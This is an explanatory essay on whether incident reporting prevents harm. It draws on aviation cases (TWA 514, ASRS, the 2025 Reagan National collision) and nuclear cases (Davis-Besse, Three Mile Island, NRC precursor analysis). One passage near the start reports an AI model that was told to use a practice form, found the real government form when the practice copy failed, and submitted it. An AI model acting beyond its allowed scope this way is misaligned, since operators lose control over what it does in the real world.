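# Learning from AI incidents: what incident reporting can and cannot prevent

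## What incident reporting is and what it could mean for it to prevent harm

Incident reporting is the practice of recording failures and near misses so that others can learn from them. Pilots, nurses, nuclear plant operators and drug manufacturers all file such reports, some by law and some by choice, and a regulator, research agency or industry body collects and studies them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews the systems of nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, dams, railways and pesticides. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence (AI). Sean McGregor, a research engineer, began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are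 AI models that take actions with tools over many steps (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. The limits matter for AI, as a case Hoefer describes shows. The AI company Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department processed none of the resulting visa applications, but the model had crossed a limit its operators set.

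A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A precursor is a smaller event that shares causes with a later, worse one. A recurrence is the same kind of failure happening again, in the same organisation or another.

Definitions of "incident" vary. Wei and Heim include near misses, while some laws require actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The question is a practical one for AI, because a fault in a single model can harm people in many deployments at once.

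### Learning and accountability

People build reporting systems for two purposes. One, which Wei and Heim call safety learning, is to help those involved adapt after past incidents and improve their processes so that less harm follows. The other is accountability, which means holding someone responsible for past harm through corrective action or penalties. One system could in principle do both, but few do, because the two purposes call for opposite designs. People won't report voluntarily to a regulator if they expect a fine. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the law protected those reports from discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other side's documents.

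Companies face the same calculation. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure.

Accountability can nevertheless prevent harm without anyone learning from the reports. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because they deterred firms from unsafe practices. If so, the duty to report itself prevented some breaches. The usual dispute about whether reporting prevents harm is about learning rather than this deterrent effect.

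### The argument and the reply

One argument against treating incident reporting as prevention is that people write reports only after something has gone wrong, too late to prevent that incident. A report provides knowledge, but knowledge alone does not make an aircraft, a hospital ward or an AI model any less dangerous. On this view, reporting serves learning, and prevention has to come from engineering, testing and rules.

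A good deal of evidence supports the claim about knowledge. In *Designing System Reforms*, Goode, Read and colleagues (2016) note safety researchers' concern that there is little evidence of organisations using incident data to choose preventive measures. They suspect a widespread belief that analysis will automatically lead to new rules and practices, and they add that investigation manuals give little guidance on how to choose a remedy once the causes are listed. Staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* (2025) described the same gap, and one said that they gathered "lots and lots of data" but were not so good at turning it into improvement.

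Supporters of reporting concede much of this. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged AI developers to share incidents but called sharing "only one part of the puzzle". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties went further in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), objecting that efforts to catalogue AI incidents rely on media reports, and that this "does not prevent incidents". Shrishak still proposed more reporting, but by developers, who would share near misses and explain how they averted something worse.

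The best-known reply comes from the founder of the AI Incident Database. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that AI systems were causing harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies repeatedly made the same mistakes. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, wrote that without a shared record, "every product team starts from zero". Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues explain in an online guide to incident reporting for AI safety that if developers can easily find past accidents and near misses and see how others dealt with them, they are better placed to avoid similar ones.

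That reply depends on a condition that McGregor's own account suggests is often not met. The database's founders hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident data. McGregor writes that eight years later this has not happened in the way they wanted, largely because a company that documents harm may be creating evidence against itself.

### Four things that "prevention" can mean

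Much of the disagreement over whether incident reporting prevents harm comes from the word "prevent". It may mean stopping the reported event itself, a recurrence in the same organisation, the same failure in other organisations, or a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

An incident report comes too late to prevent harm from the event it describes. The only exception is an event that goes on for some time, such as a slow leak or a long-running fraud, where an early report can cut the harm short.

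The argument from timing does not apply to a recurrence in the same organisation, because the next event has not happened yet. The remaining objection is that knowledge alone changes nothing. This is true, so prevention also requires people to act on what they know, but the objection does not show that they can't. According to *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents*, most construction accidents closely resemble earlier ones, so existing data could prevent them, yet spreading the information does not always change what workers do.

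Other organisations can benefit in the same way, but the lesson has to reach them first. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, treats learning within an organisation, learning across organisations and changes to regulations and standards as separate levels. Success within one company does not imply success at the other two levels. McGregor's reply applies mainly to learning across organisations, because a shared record is most useful to a team that has not yet made the mistake.

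A new kind of failure is harder to prevent through incident reporting because nobody can have reported it before. Any help must come from reports of different events that share some of its causes. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) argue in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* that accidents and near misses arise from similar sets of causes, and that defences and recovery measures determine which of the two occurs. If so, an organisation that studies its near misses can remove the cause of an accident it has never had. Reporting would then be unable to help only where a new failure has no recognisable precursors, or where nobody recognises them in time.

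### Six steps from an event to a prevented harm

For a later harm to be prevented by learning, six things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices the event.
2. Somebody reports it.
3. An analyst explains it correctly.
4. The explanation reaches people who can use it.
5. Those people act on it.
6. Their action works.

Detection and reporting both fail often enough to matter. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents, so automated monitoring alone would have left large gaps. Reporting fails when people who know about an incident see no benefit in reporting it. Wei and Heim give the example of a confidential close-call system for US railways, which only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

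Explaining why an incident happened requires technical detail and time. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the public accounts behind most entries in the AI Incident Database lack that detail. *Closing investigations* (2025) reports that rigid reporting deadlines in the English health system can lead organisations to focus on finishing an investigation rather than learning from it. Dixon and Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favour an independent board for serious AI incidents, modelled on the boards that look for the root causes of transport accidents.

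An organisation can also get all of this right and still not act. The lecture slides *Learning from incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) describe a repair at a point where the pipes of two plants crossed. People from one plant prepared the job, people from the other carried it out, and they worked on the wrong pipe. The company had devised a solution after an earlier, similar incident but had not put it into practice, because there were too many planned actions, there was too little money and nobody was in charge of carrying it out.

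Organisations check whether a remedy worked less than they check anything else. Drupsteen and colleagues studied three Dutch companies closely and found no case in which anyone had evaluated whether a remedy prevented later incidents.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends measures beyond reporting by AI developers, including independent investigation of serious cases, sharing lessons across the industry, and following up to make sure that developers carry out their planned fixes.

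Because every step depends on the one before it, the chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds 80 percent of the time. One incident then leads to prevention with a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. Now suppose that five similar incidents occur, and that each has its own independent 26 percent chance. The probability that all five lead to nothing is (1 − 0.26)⁵, about 22 percent, which leaves a 78 percent chance that at least one of them leads to prevention. The result is sensitive to the starting figure:

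| Chance of success at each step | One incident | Five incidents | Ten incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 80% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% | over 99% |

If every incident were reported but the other five steps stayed at 80 percent, the chance that all six steps succeed for a given incident would rise only from 26 to 33 percent. Raising all six steps to 90 percent would roughly double it.

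Drupsteen and colleagues divided the process of learning from incidents into 11 steps in four stages and analysed the answers of 303 Dutch safety professionals. Of these, 65 percent thought that their organisation investigated incidents well, 60 percent that it planned its response well, 51 percent that it carried out the plan well and 38 percent that it evaluated the result well. Multiplying the four figures gives about 8 percent, which the researchers interpret as the share of "learning potential" that organisations use. While 98 percent of respondents said their organisation had a formal procedure for reporting, 53 percent said it had one for evaluation.

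The 8 percent figure is rough because it is based on opinions rather than measured success, and because multiplying assumes that the stages are unrelated. The answers were strongly correlated, and organisations that did well at one stage tended to do well at the others, so the share in which all four stages work may be well above 8 percent. On these answers, it cannot exceed 38 percent.

### Why frequent failures are easier to learn from

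If each incident has a 26 percent chance of leading to prevention, it takes nearly four incidents on average before one does. That takes a few months if the failure happens monthly, but almost two centuries if it happens once every fifty years, and each incident in the meantime does its full damage. Reporting is therefore best suited to harms that are common and individually bearable.

Reporting near misses can improve the odds of preventing rarer harms. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm, and another estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. An industry that has had one disaster, or none, may still have had dozens of chances to learn, provided that near misses share causes with disasters.

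The calculation also assumes that the incidents are similar enough for one remedy to work for all of them, that the remedy lasts, and that there is time to apply it before the next incident. The least realistic assumption is independence, because an organisation that suppresses one report will probably suppress the next. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a company is willing to report this type of failure, and a company that is unwilling never reports it. The chance of prevention after five incidents is then 69 percent, rather than the 78 percent calculated under independence, and further incidents can never raise it above 80 percent.

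Frequent reporting also creates work, because people have to read the reports. In another case from their slides, Drupsteen and colleagues describe lye leaking from a tank that was supposed to be empty. Somebody reported the leak under an unclear title, and nobody investigated. The company had just run a successful campaign to encourage reporting, but it did not have enough staff to process the reports.

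## Aviation: the 1974 TWA crash, confidential reporting and the 2025 Washington collision

Commercial aviation is the usual example of an industry that learns from its near misses. Its best-known reporting system followed the 1974 TWA crash, which happened six weeks after another airline's flight had narrowly escaped a similar accident.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending towards Dulles International Airport, outside Washington, in weather that forced the crew to rely on their instruments. The plane hit a mountain 25 nautical miles northwest of the airport, and all 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975), gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before reaching the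 part of the approach where that minimum altitude applied.

The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance, a controller's permission to begin the approach to a runway. The controller cleared them 44 miles out, level at 7,000 feet, and did not tell them how low they could safely go. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 727-231 N54328, Sunday 1 December 1974* quotes the captain's response from the cockpit recording: "Eighteen hundred is the bottom." The captain had noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart but, according to the NTSB, decided it did not apply because the aircraft was not on that segment of the route. The crew also believed that a controller would not clear them for an approach until they were past all obstructions.

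About six weeks before the TWA crash, another airline's crew received a clearance for the same approach and also descended to 1,800 feet too soon, but survived. Their airline learned of the event through its anonymous safety programme and sent a notice to its own pilots, according to a passage of the NTSB report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*. An online history of the crash, *TWA Flight 514*, identifies the airline as United. The notice was a corrective action, meaning a change made because of an incident, and it may have prevented a recurrence at United, but TWA's pilots never received it.

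The crash suggests that airlines needed a way to share near misses, but the regulator already knew about the underlying problem. The NTSB listed among the contributing factors that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been aware for several years of confusion over air traffic terminology and had not resolved it. A shared report in October 1974 would have given the FAA one more example of that confusion. The report could still have saved Flight 514 if it had gone directly to TWA's pilots, who did not need a new rule to stay high or ask the controller what the clearance meant.

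### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The idea of a shared system predated the crash. In 1966 Bobbie R. Allen, who ran the safety bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board, called the industry's accumulated incident information a "sleeping giant". He said fear of lawsuits, regulation and punishment kept it out of use. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, the TWA crash prompted calls for voluntary, confidential reporting.

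The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975, but this meant asking pilots to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which does aviation research as well as space flight, began to receive the reports instead, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. NASA cannot punish pilots or airlines, and it does not pass their reports to the FAA.

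Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics, ground staff and drone operators can all file reports. The reporter describes what happened and can put a name and contact details on a detachable part of the form. A NASA analyst reads the account and may call the reporter for more detail. The analyst then removes anything that could identify the people involved, gives the report a number and returns the detachable part to the reporter. This is confidential reporting, in which the receiver knows who the reporter is but removes that information before sharing the report. An anonymous report would protect the reporter equally well, but the analyst could not call the reporter for more detail.

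The returned strip also protects the reporter. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, the pilot can show the strip to prove they reported the event. The FAA then imposes no penalty if the violation was unintentional and did not lead to an accident. Reporters can use this protection only once in five years, though they can file as many reports as they like. This protection is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report against the person who files it, or to do so only in limited ways.

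When a report describes a serious hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever might be able to remove it, such as an airline, a manufacturer or an airport, but it cannot make them act. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, and its analysts sometimes study a whole category of reports.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and some contain nothing new. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter, warns that many submissions to such systems only remind operators of hazards they already understand but find hard to avoid, and that the money might do more good elsewhere. Railways, hospitals and fire services have nevertheless copied the design, and some people have proposed doing the same for AI.

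### What the number of reports can and cannot show

ASRS receives reports only from people who noticed something and chose to write about it. The immunity gives pilots who have broken a rule an extra reason to file, but a pilot who never saw the other aircraft in a near miss has nothing to report. NASA therefore treats ASRS totals as minimums. It received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, and concluded that there had been at least that many overshoots and probably many more. These counts can establish that a problem exists, but not whether it is growing.

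A rising total is especially hard to interpret. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, examined Norway's railways, where the number of reported incidents rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. The railways might have become more dangerous, or staff might have become better at spotting hazards or more willing to report incidents that had always happened. Elvik and Voll compared the reports with accident figures but could not determine why reports had increased, partly because there were so few accidents.

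Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites research that found passengers had a higher risk of death on airlines that reported fewer incidents. It uses this finding to argue against the belief that a company can prevent accidents by reducing its minor incidents. But the research counted reports, and an airline may be safer because its staff report freely. On either interpretation, a low number of reports is poor evidence of safety.

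The fall in airline accidents since 1974 also cannot show how much ASRS has achieved, because too much else changed. After the TWA crash, controllers began to tell pilots what altitude to maintain until they reached a published segment of the approach. The FAA also required airliners to carry ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to terrain. AOPA, an American pilots' association, credits these two changes with much of the improvement from a disaster "every year or so" to a recent stretch of 15 years without a major US crash. The alarm protects a crew that has misread a clearance even if nobody has reported that mistake before.

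Both changes came out of an accident investigation, so they are still cases of learning from an incident, but they do not show that voluntary reports of near misses produced the gain.

### The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet operated by the regional carrier PSA was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport, beside the Potomac River. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the river on Helicopter Route 4, a published path that crossed beneath the approach to that runway. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on board.

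The helicopter route left very little room for error. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) explains in testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that a helicopter at the maximum altitude of 200 feet, directly over the river's eastern shoreline, would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. The gap was even smaller farther west. Safety therefore depended on helicopter pilots seeing the jets and keeping clear of them, a practice known as visual separation. That night the helicopter crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that they had no idea a collision was coming.

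There was plenty of evidence that aircraft were passing too close to one another. After the accident, investigators assembled these averages for the area around the airport:

| Source of the data | What it recorded | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports by airline pilots, 2020–2024 | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | 18 a year |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems, 2023–2025 | Instructions to pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
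| Automated FAA risk detection, 2021–2024 | Aeroplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| FAA radar-based records, 2018–2025 | Aeroplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 | 5.6 a month |

The figure of 390 a month comes from 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, which FlightGlobal reported when the NTSB released its early findings in March 2025. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, according to View from the Wing's *NTSB Issues Chilling Preliminary Report*.

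The table also shows how much voluntary reporting missed. The FAA's radar-based records contain about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet, while airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year. Even if every report had concerned one of those encounters, the pilots would have reported only about a quarter of them. Some of the rest may have looked unremarkable from the cockpit, because a helicopter pilot who can see a jet is allowed to pass near it. In other cases, the jet's crew may not have known the helicopter was there.

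### Who had the data, and why nobody acted

The Army had the least information. It took no part in the FAA's main data-sharing programme, did not ask the FAA for data and did not collect flight data from its own helicopters. Its pilots had a system for reporting hazards but hardly used it. Homendy writes that the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. The pilots whom investigators interviewed felt able to raise concerns with their superiors, so fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports, but they gave no other explanation.

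PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and some collision-avoidance data, often several months late. It had no access to the FAA's records of how close aircraft had come to one another.

Companies and agencies that flew helicopters in the area often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings on jets. A jet's collision-avoidance system warns the jet's crew, but the pilot of a helicopter without such a system may never hear of the event. The FAA had no established process for telling helicopter operators about these warnings. When one operator did learn that its helicopters had been setting them off, it changed its procedures to reduce them.

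The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had access to nearly all the data but did not identify the risk. The automated system sent it 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during that period. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but two aircraft can come dangerously close without a violation. Before the accident, the FAA had not used the radar-based records to track close encounters. Investigators found the pattern by retrospective search, going back through old records to find incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

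The airport's own tower controllers understood the danger. In May 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the later accident. Controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 or closing the part next to the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that higher management gave little explanation of why it was not adopted. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

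A near miss had led people to the right explanation and a workable remedy more than a decade before the accident, but the organisation that had to approve the remedy did not. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB names the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. More reports from pilots might have strengthened the controllers' case, but it is hard to see why they alone would have changed the outcome. Homendy says air traffic management resisted suggestions from frontline staff, some of whom feared retaliation for raising safety problems. Controllers coped with heavy traffic by what they called "making it work".

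Earlier accidents had also produced recommendations that were not adopted. After two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the NTSB urged the FAA to require air tour aircraft in busy areas to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts and warns the pilot aloud. In November 2024 the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate. The recommendation covered only air tours, so adopting it would not have equipped the jet or the helicopter in Washington. However, the NTSB's simulations suggest that with this technology the jet's crew would have had a first warning 59 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction and distance. Their actual equipment announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before.

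### What changed afterwards

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB called for a ban on helicopters on the dangerous stretch of Route 4 whenever jets were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA went further and removed that stretch from its charts. Controllers had been requesting the change since the 2013 near miss, and the FAA made it 44 days after the fatal collision.

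The FAA also used its data on close encounters to examine helicopter routes at other US airports. This kind of learning across organisations and places may prevent collisions in cities that have never had one. The published analysis did not include Reagan National. In January 2026 the FAA told the NTSB that it had studied the Washington routes separately and made further changes to the chart, but the NTSB had not received the study when it finished its report. In December 2025 the FAA had also announced a single safety management system for the whole agency.

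The investigation ended with 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Thirty-three of the recommendations went to the FAA and eight to the Army. Several address failures to learn from earlier incidents. The NTSB wants the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been in a near miss, and it wants the Army to monitor flight data and find out why its pilots do not file reports. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, so carrying them out depends on the same agencies that had failed to act before.

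### Do reported incidents still resemble the next accident?

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, argued in 2001 that incident reports lose much of their value for predicting disasters once a system has become very safe. In an ordinary system, accidents follow from serious errors or breakdowns, and smaller versions of the same failures appear in the reports beforehand. In a very safe system, most of those failures have already been fixed. Amalberti argued that the remaining accidents usually come from a combination of factors, none of which could cause even a serious incident alone. Analysts have trouble spotting such combinations in advance.

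Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* quotes this argument and takes it further, arguing that normal work, rather than incidents, precedes accidents in very safe systems. Its main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in the tail failed for lack of grease. The aircraft's manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the part every 300 to 350 flight hours, but a series of small, approved changes extended the interval at Alaska Airlines to about 2,550 hours. Mechanics did the job at night from a lift, reaching through panels barely big enough for one hand. They would not have thought to report these conditions because they always did the job that way.

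Parts of the Washington collision fit this account well. The jet's crew were flying a normal approach. Using visual separation was routine, and so was giving one controller responsibility for both helicopters and aeroplanes. These routine practices combined with darkness, an infrequently used runway and a radio instruction that the helicopter crew only partly heard. The helicopter was above the route's maximum altitude, but that was common too. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) reports that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the limits at least once. The Army's reporting systems contained no near misses.

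Yet the reports described precursors of the collision that happened in almost the same place. Pilots and controllers had reported helicopters flying too high, trouble with radio communication and the strain of combining the two controllers' jobs. Homendy cites an ASRS report from July 2015 about a near miss between a helicopter and an aeroplane circling to land on runway 33, the same manoeuvre the PSA jet was flying.

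One accident cannot refute a claim about what usually happens, and hindsight makes the match between the data and the collision look clearer than it would have in 2024. The FAA's data showed clusters of close encounters in several places around the airport, including the approaches to two other runways. Nobody could have known which cluster would lead to a collision, or when, but the controllers only needed to recognise that helicopters and jets were flying too close together and to move the route. Amalberti's argument is about predicting disasters, and people can often remove a hazard without predicting what it will cause.

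Dekker's objection is harder to answer with voluntary reports, because people do not report what they consider normal. Automatic records avoid this problem, and in Washington they captured hundreds of encounters a month that no pilot reported. Someone still has to decide which encounters are too close, and the FAA had no standard definition before the collision. The NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt one and to publish a database of every encounter that meets it.

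## Nuclear power: learning about a rare catastrophe from smaller events

The FAA had hundreds of close encounters a month to study. The nuclear industry has far less evidence, because core meltdowns, the accidents it most wants to avoid, are very rare. A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and if the water covering it boils away, the fuel can melt within hours. The worst such accident at a US power plant followed a very similar event at another plant 18 months earlier.

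### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost part of the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. According to a worksheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit.

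The operators judged the amount of water in the system by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that holds both water and steam and keeps the pressure steady. With the valve open, pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil, which pushed more water into the tank. The level rose although the system was losing water, so the operators wrongly concluded that there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the valve was open, and they closed a backup valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and the core was unharmed.

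Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), the reactor's manufacturer, sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate. In November 1977 Kelly proposed clearer instructions for operators at other plants. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, repeated the warning more forcefully, saying that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Dunn wanted B&W to tell operators not to stop the emergency pumps merely because the water level looked high. Colleagues raised questions about the proposal that nobody settled, and the instructions never went out.

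At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, also made by B&W, lost its water supply while running at 97 percent power. The relief valve opened and stuck open. When a light in the control room went off, the operators assumed the valve had closed. They saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for 2 hours 22 minutes, and more than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. If the operators had left the pumps running, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenient shutdown.

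Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the Pennsylvania crew in an article titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

### Where the warning stopped

At Davis-Besse, the first three of the six steps from an event to a prevented harm succeeded. The operators noticed the stuck valve, the plant reported it, and Dunn correctly explained why it was dangerous. The fourth step failed because the explanation did not reach the people who ran B&W's other reactors. In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks" and that heeding it could have prevented the accident.

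B&W had other chances to pass on the lesson. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident, but B&W had not told its customers. In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent B&W a report with much the same concern as Dunn's. B&W took nine months to reply and did not warn the plants.

The regulator knew about Davis-Besse too. An NRC summary of plant events listed the incident under "valve malfunctions" and described how far the pressure had fallen. Anyone looking for lessons about operator training would have had little reason to check that category.

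Even a prompt warning from B&W might have had little effect. The analysts who screened other plants' reports at Three Mile Island had no nuclear background and no instructions on what to look for. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the recipient in the training department often left them unread for several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. Dunn wrote 13 months before the accident, so a warning could still have arrived in time, but somebody at the plant would have had to recognise its importance.

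Three Mile Island also had its own precursor about a year earlier, when its relief valve stuck open. The plant responded by adding an indicator light, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The light misled the operators in 1979, and the Commission found that this corrective action had added to the confusion.

A better test of whether the lesson could prevent harm came in February 1980, 11 months after the accident. A relief valve stuck open at Crystal River in Florida, another B&W plant, and about 70 percent of the instruments in one control system failed or gave wrong readings. The operators kept the emergency pumps running because they did not have enough information to justify stopping them. About 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled into the containment building, but the core did not melt. The operators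 had done what Dunn wanted, with worse instruments than the crew in Pennsylvania had, though one success cannot prove that the new training was the reason.

### What the industry and the regulator built

In 1979 the US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its purpose, according to the IChemE's *Three Mile Island incident summary*, was to promote excellence in training, management and operations. INPO collects reports of events, shares the lessons and sends teams of experienced staff to inspect member plants. It gives each plant a confidential grade, which the industry's mutual insurer considers when setting premiums. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because after Three Mile Island they knew that one operator's accident could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

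The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each reported event came to core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a committee reviewing the agency's methods had recommended analysing precursors in this way in 1978, before the accident. The programme is now part of the NRC's research office, separate from the staff who license reactors.

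Plants must report certain failures to the NRC. A contractor screens the reports and discards about 85 percent. Analysts study the rest and send each plant their findings for comment before publishing them. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports in 2024. Of these, 24 passed the first screening and nine proved to be precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported. Reports can also miss combinations of faults. A plant does not usually have to report the failure of one of several backup systems, so an analyst may not learn that another was out of service at the same time.

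### How a near miss becomes a number

The analysts use a computer model of each plant, built around event trees. An event tree is a diagram that branches wherever equipment or an operator could succeed or fail, with a probability on each branch. To analyse a real event, they set the failures that occurred as certain, leave the other probabilities mostly unchanged, and add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would lead to core damage.

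In 1977, Davis-Besse lost its water supply and a valve stuck. According to the NRC's worksheet, core damage would also have required the operators to fail to close the backup valve. The programme puts the chance of core damage from the event at 1 in 1,000.

That rating looks too low for operators with the training of the time. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident, and the core melted the tenth time. If each event had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the chance of any core damage in ten events would have been only about 1 percent. The ten events differed, and a single accident is weak evidence, but the comparison shows how much the rating depends on assumptions about operators.

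Sometimes a plant discovers broken equipment before it is needed in an emergency. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In 2024, for example, the programme counted a 274-day fault in the ventilation control for an emergency generator at the Catawba plant in South Carolina.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if the event's probability of leading to core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least 1 in a million, although the threshold is higher for some reactor shutdowns. It calls the event a significant precursor if the figure is at least 1 in 1,000.

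The numbers allow analysts to estimate the frequency of an accident that has not happened. Suppose that a group of reactors has ten precursors over 1,000 reactor-years, and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage. (One reactor running for a year is one reactor-year.) The expected number of accidents is

10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 in 1,000 reactor-years,

or about one per million reactor-years. The United States has 95 operating reactors, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), so the fleet would accumulate the 1,000 reactor-years in about ten and a half years. At that rate it would expect one core-damage accident in roughly 10,500 years.

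Counting accidents alone could not produce such an estimate. If 1,000 reactor-years pass without an accident, analysts can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than about one accident per 330 reactor-years. The true rate could be one per 500 reactor-years or one per million. Near misses can narrow this range if the analysts correctly judge how likely each one was to become an accident. If one of the ten precursors had actually had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in core damage, the estimated accident rate would be 11 times as high.

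Real precursors are just as uneven. Hunter reports 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme's history, and two of them account for about 65 percent of the combined risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of an organisation's safety.

The NRC also publishes a list of every significant precursor it has identified. Adding up their probabilities gives a rough idea of how many core-damage accidents to expect from them:

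| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of probabilities | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1973 to the Three Mile Island accident | 28 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After the accident to mid-2024 | 21 | 0.1 | 0 |

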